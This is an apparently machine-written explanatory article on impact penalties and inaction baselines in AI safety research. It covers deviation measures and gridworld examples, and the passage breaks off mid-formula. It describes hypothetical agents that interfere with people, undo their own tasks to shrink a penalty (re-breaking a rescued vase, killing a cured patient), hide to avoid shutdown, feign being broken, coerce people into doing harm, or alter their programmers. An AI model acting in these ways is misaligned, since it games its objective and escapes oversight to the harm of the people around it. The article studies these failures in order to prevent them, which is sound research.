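# Inaction baselines in impact measurement: judging what an AI agent changed when the world is changing anyway

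## What an impact penalty compares

Impact measurement is a branch of AI safety research that tries to make an agent finish its task while changing the rest of the world no more than the task requires. Its main tool is the impact penalty, an amount the designer subtracts from the agent's reward in proportion to how far the world departs from a baseline. The baseline is the state or course of events used for comparison. Researchers have proposed several baselines, including the state of the world when the agent started work and the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing.

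The research addresses the side effects problem, which comes from a gap in how designers describe tasks. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so a tiny gain on the task can lead an agent to cause major damage elsewhere. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since the direct path is quicker and the reward is the same. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list every such thing beforehand.

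Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. The word "unnecessary" matters because some objectives require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase example with one in which an agent has to make an omelette. The agent could avoid breaking the vase by taking a little longer to walk round it, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A usable penalty has to stop the agent from breaking the vase and still let it break the eggs.

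The difficulty resembles the older frame problem of classical AI, which is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged without writing out an endless list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, make this comparison because a designer who wants no side effects would need a similarly endless list of things the agent should leave alone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent treats everything else. Designers usually get the first part roughly right, because it is what they are thinking about. An impact penalty is a crude substitute for the second part. It rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a large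 unplanned change is more likely to do harm than good.

Agents built on language models can also complete a task while changing things they should have left alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal. In many of these runs, the model guessed at an ambiguous request when it should have asked. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The test checked every change against a list of permitted changes written for each task, rather than against a baseline. An impact penalty is meant to save the work of writing such lists.

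### The agent and its reward

Most work on impact penalties uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, a complete description of whatever matters (where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole), and the agent picks an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives how many points the agent collects. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

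Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A value function gives the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from each state onwards under some policy. Below, the value of a state means its value under the best policy. A Q-value is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes a particular action in a state and acts as well as possible afterwards.

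A noop (short for "no operation") is an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The world may still change during a noop, but the agent contributes nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead gives the world a separate set of transition probabilities for the case in which nobody deploys the agent at all. These can differ from the probabilities under a noop, since people have to walk around even an idle robot standing in a corridor.

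### The penalised reward

With these terms, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues use is a short formula. After taking action aₜ in state sₜ and arriving in state sₜ₊₁, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the ordinary task reward. The symbol s′ stands for the baseline state. The deviation measure d is the rule that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and the weight β sets how many points of reward one unit of deviation costs.

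The penalty's weight, β, determines whether the agent treats breaking eggs differently from breaking a vase. Suppose that breaking either one gives a deviation of 0.2, that walking round the vase loses the agent 1 point, and that the omelette is worth 50. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent incurs the penalty only once. With β = 20, the penalty for each breakage is 4 points, which is more than the detour loses and far less than the omelette earns, so the agent spares the vase and breaks the eggs. Any β between 5 and 250 gives the same result. Below 5 the agent smashes the vase, and above 250 it refuses to cook. The formula doesn't mark any effect as intended; the agent accepts an effect only when the task reward it gains exceeds the penalty. If the designer rewards speed so heavily that the detour loses more points than the penalty, the agent will still break the vase.

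A rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette, however high the reward, although hard constraints like this are simpler than a weighted penalty and safety researchers often use them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) loosely interprets the penalty's weight, λ, as how wrong the designer believes the task reward might be.

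The designer can change s′ and d independently. Krakovna and colleagues made this separation explicit and used it to trace the sources of bad behaviour. They traced two faults to the baseline: interference, in which the agent, for a reason other than its task, prevents changes it did not cause, and offsetting, in which it counteracts the effects of its own earlier actions to bring the world back towards the baseline. They traced a third fault, insensitivity to the size of the damage, to the deviation measure. If a penalty does not separate the baseline from the deviation measure, a designer whose agent misbehaves cannot tell which one to fix.

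Later writers kept the split and added to it. Lindner and colleagues count the weight as a third design decision. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add the agent's model of the world, since an agent can avoid only the consequences it can predict. The description of the state also matters. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an environment with a spinning fan may count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the state and measures distance.

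### Three deviation measures

A room with two vases, A and B, is enough to show how the main deviation measures differ. The agent can break either vase but cannot repair it. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only A broken, only B broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both vases whole.

The first two measures depend on reachability. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

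R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and E stands for the average over chance. With γ = 1 and no randomness, reachability is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it cannot. With a smaller γ, distant states count as partly lost. If the agent could glue a vase together in ten steps, then with γ = 0.9 the whole vase would have a reachability of about 0.35. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna gave this as the reason why a mended vase still costs the agent something: going round it would have kept the intact states closer.

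**Unreachability** is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

In the two-vase room, with γ = 1, breaking vase A makes the baseline unreachable and gives a deviation of 1, and so does breaking both vases. Once the task has forced one irreversible act, further damage does not increase the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, make this point about a closely related measure, a bonus for keeping the starting state reachable. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire have the same effect on that bonus.

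**Relative reachability** looks at every state x, asks how much less reachable it has become compared with the baseline, and takes the average over all |S| states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

When both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four states. When only A is broken, it can reach two, so the deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. When both are broken, it can reach only its current state, so the deviation is 3/4 = 0.75. Because of the "max", only losses of reachability count.

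**Attainable utility**, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with goals. The attainable utility of a state, Vᵣ(s), is the most reward that the agent could still collect from that state under a given reward function r. The designer picks a set of such functions, and the deviation is the average change across the set:

d(s; s′) = (1/|R|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

where |R| is the number of reward functions. Take γ = 0.9 and three of them. One pays 1 point for every step in which vase A is whole, one does the same for vase B, and a perverse third pays 1 point for every step in which A lies in pieces. From the baseline, the first two are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The third is worth 9, because the agent needs a step to break the vase. After A breaks, the three values are 0, 10 and 10. The changes are 10, 0 and 1, and the deviation is 11/3, or about 3.7. With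 both vases broken it is 21/3 = 7.

| State compared with "both vases whole" | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase A broken | 1 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Both vases broken | 1 | 0.75 | 7 |

The numbers in different columns are on different scales, so each measure needs its own β.

The third reward function illustrates another difference. Attainable utility takes the absolute change, so it penalizes the agent for gaining an ability as well as for losing one. A more capable agent need not be a problem, but Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the case of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down if it does nothing. By hiding, the agent can do far more than it could when switched off, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains can also discourage the agent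 from making changes that people want.

Relative reachability and attainable utility belong to one family. Give the agent one reward function per state, each paying 1 point for being in that state and nothing otherwise, and attainable utility becomes a version of relative reachability, provided that the agent cannot enter the same state twice. Turner and colleagues went the other way and drew their reward functions at random. They also wrote the penalty in terms of Q-values, as the sum over all the reward functions of

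|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|

and divided it by a scaling term so that the units in which the rewards happen to be written would not matter. This version has a baseline built into it, since it compares the action with a noop in the same state.

### Three baselines, and where they part

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent was deployed. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since deployment. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had skipped only its last action.

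In a static world, where only the agent changes anything, the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. The inaction baseline after t steps is I applied t times to the starting state s₀, where I(s) is the state that follows s after one noop. A noop changes nothing in a static world, so I(s) = s and the result is always s₀. The stepwise baseline differs even here, because it starts from the state the agent has just left. If an agent in a room with two vases breaks vase A on its first step and then stands still, the starting-state and inaction baselines on the second step both give a room with two whole vases. The stepwise baseline gives a room in which A is already broken, so the deviation from it is zero.

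Now suppose a gust of wind knocks over and breaks vase B on the third step, whatever the agent does, and the agent stands still throughout. The starting-state baseline is still a room with two whole vases, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5, the same as if the agent had broken the vase itself. The inaction baseline includes the gust, so it matches the actual state, a room with B broken, and the penalty is 0.

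The gap also affects the penalty for the agent's own acts. If the agent breaks A and the wind breaks B, the deviation is 0.75 from the starting state but 0.25 from the inaction baseline. In the still room, breaking A alone gave a deviation of 0.5. The agent's act is the same in both cases, but it destroys fewer options when B would be lost anyway.

This is why impact is harder to measure in a changing world. If only the agent can change things, the designer can record the starting state once and keep using it as the baseline. If other things change too, comparing against that record mixes the agent's effects with changes that would have happened anyway. The inaction baseline separates the two, but nobody can observe it, so the agent has to predict it from a model of what would have happened had it done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model, which is feasible only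 in an environment as simple as a small gridworld.

Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline also rests on an assumption about what makes the present situation good. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged the world as they want it. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will arrange it that way if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that those processes, including other people, will do so while they keep adjusting to what the agent does.

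## Comparing with the starting state

The starting-state baseline, s′ₜ = s₀ at every time step t, is the simplest to compute because it needs no prediction. Naiff and Goel drop it from their review because people and natural processes keep changing the world, and the baseline gives the agent a reason to reverse those changes. Most later baselines are attempts to fix this problem.

### Being able to go back

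The baseline comes from safe exploration, the study of how an agent can learn by trying things without damaging itself or its surroundings. Exploration algorithms usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that this is false of most physical systems. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own. They therefore restricted the agent to δ-safe policies. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy exists that brings it back to its home state s₀ with probability at least δ. The condition applies to whole policies rather than single states because an action with a small risk of disaster may be acceptable once but not if the agent keeps repeating it.

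In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted to spare people the work of resetting a robot's surroundings after every attempt at a task. Their agent learns a forward policy, which pursues the task, and a reset policy, which is rewarded for reaching the kind of state in which attempts begin. Before taking an action that the forward policy proposes, the agent checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability that the agent could still get back. When the value falls below a threshold, the agent abandons the attempt and the reset policy takes over. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task.

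Both methods constrain learning so that the agent can return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues identify them as the source of the starting-state baseline, which turns this constraint into a penalty. The methods suit a world that stays the same until the agent returns and where the agent can undo most of its mistakes. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) found that agents trained without outside resets get permanently trapped more often as the irreversible part of the environment grows. Neither method can distinguish the agent's own irreversible changes from those made by others.

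### Clocks, trains and sushi

Comparing with the starting state can penalize an agent for changes it did not cause, such as the ticking of a clock. Suppose the state of a room is the number on a counter, which goes up by one at each step from 0 to 9 unless the agent holds it still. At the start, all ten states are reachable. After five ticks, the numbers 0 to 4 can no longer be reached, so the relative reachability deviation from the starting state, without discounting, is 5/10 = 0.5. By the time the counter shows 9, the deviation is 0.9. An agent that does nothing therefore incurs a growing penalty, which it could avoid by holding the counter at 0.

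Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, ran a test much like this with a toy train. The train moves along a track by itself and breaks if the agent steps on it. The agent's task is to reach a purple door. They penalized one of the agents they tested for any departure from a list of features recorded at the start, which includes each possible position of the train and whether the train is broken. This agent immediately breaks the train, and its only reason to do so is the penalty, which the designer added to prevent damage. A running train differs from the starting list in two entries, because it has left one position and occupied another, while a train broken on the spot differs in only one.

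In the Sushi gridworld, which Krakovna and colleagues built to isolate this behaviour, the agent interferes with a person. The agent is in a restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after each action the agent takes. The belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry human at the far end, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and loses nothing for moving. It can go left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or it can step into the dish's square on the way and knock the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

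The task reward is the same on both routes, so the agent's choice depends only on the penalty. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the human eats it, and every state that contains an intact dish becomes unreachable. Those states were reachable from the starting state, so the agent is penalised for losing them. If it knocks the dish off the belt, the dish survives and at least some of those states remain reachable. Suppose the human's meal puts 60 per cent of all states out of reach and moving the dish puts 20 per cent out of reach. With β = 0.1, the penalties on arrival are 0.06 and 0.02. The difference is tiny beside a reward of 50, but the agent receives that reward either way. Lowering β doesn't help, since any positive weight still favours knocking the dish off the belt.

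The same result can occur without the tie. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 version of the restaurant, an agent with a bonus for keeping its options open takes the interfering route even though it is longer.

When the starting state is the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both lead the agent to take the dish. Unreachability doesn't, but only because the agent in this world can't restore the exact starting state whatever it does. The deviation is therefore 1 on either route, so the penalty doesn't affect the agent's choice. A designer who tested only unreachability might wrongly conclude that the starting state is a safe baseline.

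### When a penalty creates a reason to interfere

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turned the informal idea of interference into a definition. It needs a baseline policy π′, the default course of action, such as a series of noops. The agent should depart from this policy only to complete its task. To find out whether an extra term in the reward gives it some other reason to depart, they set the task reward to zero everywhere and leave the extra term, r_aux, in place. The no-reward value of a policy π is then the discounted total of the extra term alone:

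W_π(s₀) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ r_aux(s₁) + γ² r_aux(s₂) + …]

An interference incentive exists if some policy π_int satisfies

W_π_int(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

Without the task reward, only the extra term can make departing from the default score higher than following it. The test also works for penalties, since a penalty is a negative r_aux. The Sushi agent fails the test under relative reachability because, even with no reward at the goal square, it would score higher by rescuing the dish than by standing still.

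The example has two states: x₀, in which the dish is whole, and x₁, in which the human has eaten it. The world starts in x₀. Under the baseline policy, the agent does nothing, and the world moves to x₁ and stays there. The agent can also keep the world in x₀ indefinitely.

The extra term here is a bonus for being able to carry out whatever task somebody sets next. Each possible next task is to reach one of the two states, and F(i) is the probability that the task will be to reach xᵢ. The value of that task, Vᵢ(s), is the reachability of xᵢ from the present state. The bonus at each step is

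r_aux(s) = β(1 − γ)[F(0)V₀(s) + F(1)V₁(s)]

where β is the weight of future tasks and 1 − γ is the chance that the present task ends at that step. With γ = 0.9 and both tasks equally likely, the numbers are:

| | Dish whole (x₀) | Dish eaten (x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the task "reach x₀" | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the task "reach x₁" | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Bonus per step | 0.095β | 0.05β |

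Both policies collect the same 0.095β in the first state, so that term drops out of the comparison. The discount weights on all later steps, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, add up to 9. By keeping the human from eating, the agent holds the world in x₀ and earns a later bonus of 9 × 0.095β = 0.855β, nearly twice the 9 × 0.05β = 0.45β it would earn by letting the world move on.

The incentive exists because the agent can go from x₀ to x₁ in one step but can never get back. In general, the agent has this incentive whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). At γ = 0.9, the incentive disappears only if the task that needs an eaten dish is at least ten times as likely as the task that needs a whole one. At γ = 0.99, it must be at least a hundred times as likely, so a more patient agent has a reason to interfere under a wider range of assumptions about what people will ask it to do next.

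A bonus for keeping the starting state reachable is the special case F(0) = 1, in which the only possible future task is to return to the start. Holding the world in x₀ then earns 0.9β after the first step, while letting it move on earns nothing. The condition for an incentive holds for any discount. The designer can avoid this result by counting only the future tasks that would still be possible after inaction, as Krakovna and colleagues go on to do.

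### Clinginess and its opposite

A capable agent with the same incentive could interfere with far more than a dish. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (Turner, 2018) calls an agent clingy if it stops other people from affecting the world as well as limiting its own effects. If the agent is penalized for every change, whoever makes it, then anyone free to act could cause it future penalties, and it may minimize those penalties by taking precautions against everyone.

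The natural remedy is to penalize the agent only for its own effects, but the agent and the people around it respond to each other. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person who finds it there decides to break it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have been out of the person's way and survived. A comparison with inaction therefore penalizes the agent for the person's decision. Turner developed a more elaborate comparison, repeated at every step, that lets people respond to what the agent has actually done without penalizing the agent for their effects.

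An agent that is not penalized for other people's effects can avoid the penalty by getting those people to do its "dirty work", for example by threatening them or coercing them more directly. To prevent this, the designer would need a rule that distinguishes forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something ordinary, after which someone happens to break a vase. Turner could not find such a rule that avoided judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and ended the essay more pessimistic about a concise solution than before. The thought experiment gives the agent perfect foresight and a correct list of everyone else who acts. Those assumptions make it easier to assign responsibility, so dropping them would hardly resolve the dilemma.

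A commenter on the essay doubted that penalising the agent for people's reactions must lead it to immobilise them, since immobilising people is itself a very large effect. The agent might instead avoid influencing them more than it had to. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset its own effects. The commenter's objection has some force if the baseline includes what people would otherwise have done, because immobilised people are then a long way from it, but it has much less force against the starting-state baseline. People going about their lives steadily move the world away from the state it was in when the agent arrived, so immobilising them would keep the world closer to that state.

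### Reading preferences from the starting state

The starting state is a poor target to preserve, but it contains a lot of information about what people want. If people have already arranged a place to suit themselves, which is an assumption behind this baseline, its condition is evidence of their preferences. Shah and colleagues set out to use that evidence. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it.

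Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. It takes a candidate reward function with parameters θ and supposes that a person, Alice, has been acting on it for T steps, usually choosing better actions over worse ones but sometimes making mistakes. It then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have ended in the state the robot observes:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

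and looks for the θ that makes this sum largest. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times, and that a person who didn't care about the vase would have had a 10 per cent chance of breaking it on each crossing. The vase would then have survived with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If she does care and always walks round it, its survival is certain. The intact vase is thus about eight times as likely if she cares. The same reasoning gives no verdict on a carpet that looks the same whether or not people walk on it. If footsteps would show, a spotless carpet is evidence that people have kept off it, an example that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses.

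In the toy train test, the method gave a negative weight to broken trains and no weight to the train's position, since no preference about position helped to explain what the robot saw. The robot walked round the train. The method can also lead a robot to change things, which an impact penalty can't do. In one test, the designer gave the robot no task reward, and the robot saw a basket with two apples beside some apple trees. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and went on picking them. In another, a toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running, but the task reward covered only reaching a door. Agents with an impact penalty treated the use of a battery as a side effect and let the train stop. The robot that had inferred Alice's preferences from the starting state delivered the battery.

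The inference fails where Alice's behaviour left no evidence. Shah and colleagues placed a vase directly on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken from her known starting point. The robot concluded that she was indifferent to the vase and broke it, while the agents with simple penalties went round it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she would have met the vase, and it avoided the vase. Some preferences never leave such evidence. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method would never infer that they want it. The tests also relied on small gridworlds with known dynamics and hand-written features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the known dynamics and hand-written features with learned models, and reproduced a specific skill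 in simulated physical environments from a single observed state.

Krakovna and colleagues predict that Shah and colleagues' method would still interfere in a changing environment, since it also relies on the starting state. The toy train is only weak evidence against this, because the train's movement doesn't use anything up. A dish on a conveyor belt is a harder case. It is whole at the start because the human hasn't yet had the chance to eat it, but a robot that assumed the human had been free to eat for some time could infer that the human prefers it whole. The robot can't tell from a single state whether people have finished an arrangement or are halfway through it. It would have to infer that from its model of how the state came about, especially its estimate of T, the length of time people have been acting.

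## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acts

The inaction baseline replaces the record of the starting state with a prediction of what the world would look like by now if the agent had done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a version of it for AI systems far more powerful than a gridworld agent. They were concerned with orders that sound harmless but can cause harm when a very capable system carries them out. An AI told to filter spam from one email account, for example, could succeed by shutting down the internet. They wanted such an AI to leave the world close to how it would have been without the AI.

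### A machine that never starts

Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the impact penalty and μ is its weight. The designer puts a ceiling on u but none on R. Suppose that u runs from 0 to 50 and μ is 1. Any plan with an R above 50 then scores below zero, however well it performs the task. Without the ceiling, an AI that makes paperclips could justify any amount of damage by making enough of them.

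To calculate R, the AI needs to compare against a world in which it never starts. Armstrong and Levinstein make its start depend on a signal sent along a wire. Part of the wire runs through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. R measures how far the likely futures given X differ from those given ¬X. If a town has a 30 per cent chance of flooding in both cases, the flood adds nothing to R. If the AI's plan would raise the chance to 80 per cent, the two cases differ by 50 percentage points.

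The gas is there because probabilities given ¬X make sense only if ¬X could happen. The designer can make ¬X as unlikely as they like, and so be almost certain that the AI will start, because the probability of a flood given ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is. The randomness also helps, like a coin toss in a medical trial. Since the gas has no connection with the weather or the economy, any systematic difference between the two cases should come from the AI.

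Some of that difference has nothing to do with what the AI decides. People who see their expensive machine fail to start will probably try again. Suppose the AI has a plan that would ruin a city's water supply, and there is a 90 per cent chance that, after a failed start, somebody would restart it and it would carry out the same plan. The water supply is certain to fail given X and 90 per cent likely to fail given ¬X, so the difference is only 0.1, a tenth of what it would be if nobody tried again. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this problem in a footnote and suggest making the AI disregard repeated attempts, but they don't work out how.

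Running the AI also changes the world. The AI draws electricity, so R can't include the AI's own consumption among the quantities it compares, but it could include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. People's reactions are harder to exclude. News that the AI had done anything at all might spread and affect economic policy or the later development of AI. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that no value of μ would then be safe, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact.

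Their precaution is to seal the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is on, and any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions. The box isn't meant to stop the AI from acting. If the AI's job is to send out a message, a coherent message would reveal that it had started. They therefore suggest putting a human or a chatbot in the box to write one if the AI stays off. The penalty then gives the AI a reason to imitate that human or chatbot perfectly. This suggests a problem for machines that can't work in a box. A robot in plain view could lower its penalty by pretending to be broken, since a broken robot looks much like one that never started.

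### A machine that starts and does nothing

Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, used a simpler version that compares the world with a run of noops. The baseline at step t is

s′ₜ = Iᵗ(s₀)

where I, as before, gives the state that follows one noop. If chance plays a part, the result is a range of possible states with a probability for each, and Lindner and colleagues define the baseline in that form. For a system whose actions are pieces of text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the noop.

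The two versions can assign different penalties to the same behavior. Suppose a robot delivers medicines in a hospital. If it never starts, the nurses carry the medicines themselves and somebody calls a technician. If it starts and then takes only noops, the nurses may wait an hour for it before they give up. A robot that stands idle after starting matches the second world exactly and incurs no penalty. Compared with the first world, it has delayed the medicines by an hour, and the penalty includes that delay.

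Using noops as the baseline therefore removes the effect of the machine's mere presence, but the designer has to imagine people living beside a machine that is on and never does anything. That is easy for 20 steps in a gridworld, where nobody reacts to an idle robot. Over a year in a hospital, somebody would repair or replace the machine, and the baseline would have to include the replacement's work. Switching a machine off can also be awkward to express as a policy. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that an environment may not offer a noop. The rest of this section assumes that it does.

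### Why outside changes cancel

The inaction baseline fixes the interference problem in the counter example from the previous section. After the agent does nothing for five steps, the counter is at 5 in both the real world and the baseline, so the deviation is 0, compared with 0.5 under the starting-state baseline.

Now suppose the agent holds the counter at 0 for those five steps. It can still reach all ten numbers, while the baseline can reach only five. A relative reachability measure that counts only losses gives a deviation of 0, so holding the counter doesn't benefit the agent. If the measure also counts gains, the deviation is 5/10 = 0.5, and the agent would do better to let the counter run.

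The Sushi environment works the same way. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the belt carries it to the human, who eats it, just as in the world where the agent never acts. States with an intact dish become unreachable at the same moment in both worlds. The agent can't reduce the penalty by rescuing the dish, because the penalty for leaving it alone is already zero.

This argument holds for any deviation measure that is never negative and is zero when the two states are identical. In a deterministic environment, an agent that takes only noops follows the baseline exactly, so its penalty is zero at every step. No policy can have a lower penalty, so the penalty alone never gives the agent a reason to act. Krakovna and colleagues prove a matching result in the 2020 paper for a bonus calculated against the inaction baseline. In a deterministic environment, no policy receives more of the bonus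 than the baseline policy does.

Random events may not cancel out between the real world and the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an idle agent in a room where a human has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose the agent's model samples the baseline outcome separately. The vase then breaks only in the real world with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and only in the baseline with the same probability, so the two worlds differ in 18 per cent of runs even though the agent has done nothing. If the agent locks the human out, the real vase always survives and the worlds differ in only 10 per cent of runs. A measure that counts every difference therefore gives the agent a reason to lock the human out.

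Krakovna and colleagues would like random events to turn out the same way in both worlds, so that a human who was going to knock over the vase does so in both. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by using the same random numbers twice, but they say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else. Armstrong and Levinstein's version avoids this problem by comparing probabilities. If the agent is idle, the vase has a 10 per cent chance of breaking whether or not the AI is on, so R is zero. But comparing probabilities would not detect an agent that locked the human out and then broke the vase itself one time in ten, because the probability would still be 10 per cent.

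### Saving a vase and breaking it again

Krakovna and colleagues designed the Vase world to show how the inaction baseline fails. It resembles the Sushi world, except that the conveyor belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put.

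In the baseline, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. After the agent rescues the vase, the real world differs from the baseline, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The agent has already collected its 50 points and can't lose them. If it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, the real world matches the baseline again and the penalty stops.

Under a simplified penalty with no discounting, the agent loses 2 points for every step at which the real world differs from the baseline. The agent takes the vase off the belt on step 1.

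- If it then leaves the vase alone, it pays on all 20 steps and finishes with 50 − 20 × 2 = 10 points.
- If it puts the vase back on step 2 and the vase has broken by step 6, it pays on only the first five steps and finishes with 50 − 5 × 2 = 40 points.

Breaking the vase is worth 30 points to the agent. It would get nothing for standing still from the start, so it completes the task and then undoes it. Changing the size of the charge doesn't help:

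| Charge per step | Do nothing | Save the vase and leave it | Save the vase and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | −50 | 25 |
| 12 | 0 | −190 | −10 |

With any positive charge, the agent scores higher by putting the vase back than by leaving it safe. With a charge above 10, it ignores the vase altogether. Between 2.5 and 10, the agent would refuse the task if it had to leave the vase safe, but it accepts because it can break the vase afterwards. It still earns the full task reward, so that reward alone wouldn't reveal the breakage.

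The starting-state baseline avoids this problem in the Vase world. The vase was whole when the agent arrived, so a rescued vase is closer to the starting state than a broken one. In the Sushi world, the same baseline led the agent to take a person's lunch. The belts in the two worlds are nearly the same, but the agent should prevent the coming event in the Vase world and leave it alone in the Sushi world. Neither baseline contains the information needed to distinguish these cases. Marklund and colleagues point out that research on side effects uses its baseline to measure and limit change, not as a standard of performance. If the deviation measure treats improvements and harms alike, the agent in the Vase world is penalized as much for improving on the do-nothing outcome as for making it worse by the same amount.

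The proof about interference still holds, because it compares whole policies from the start. An agent that never touches the vase receives no penalty, and no policy can do better. But an agent that has collected 50 points for a rescue is no longer following the baseline, and the proof doesn't cover what it should do next.

### The patient who should have died

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose an agent cures a patient who would otherwise have died within a month, and its designer rewards it once, on the day of the cure. After a month, the patient is dead in the baseline and alive in reality. The agent can make reality more like the baseline by killing the patient or letting them die of something else.

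The incentive may be stronger than it was for the vase, which stays on its shelf. A living person goes back to work, spends money and perhaps has children, so the world moves further from the baseline each year. If the penalty is 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second and so on, it totals 55 points after ten years, which is more than a reward of 50. An agent that couldn't undo the cure would then do better not to treat the patient.

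Arbital's *Low impact*, a page on a website that explained problems in AI alignment, applies this to a far more capable AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI is penalized in proportion to the expected distance between the outcome of its plan and the outcome of doing nothing. It might model the world's death rate as a single quantity, cure cancer, and then act to keep the annual number of deaths constant. If the measure includes only the total, other people's deaths could restore the baseline without harm to anyone the AI had cured, so the designer's choice of what to measure affects who is in danger.

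People's responses to the cure also count as departures from the baseline. Arbital describes one AI that alters its programmers so that they keep behaving as if it had done nothing, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to how it would otherwise have been. These are thought experiments about a system with almost unlimited power, and nobody has observed anything like them. The reasoning is the same as in the Vase world, but these AIs have more ways of getting back to the baseline.

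### When undoing the task pays

Once the agent has its reward, only the remaining penalties and the cost of acting matter. It gains by undoing its work whenever

β · Σₜ [d(leave)ₜ − d(undo)ₜ] > C

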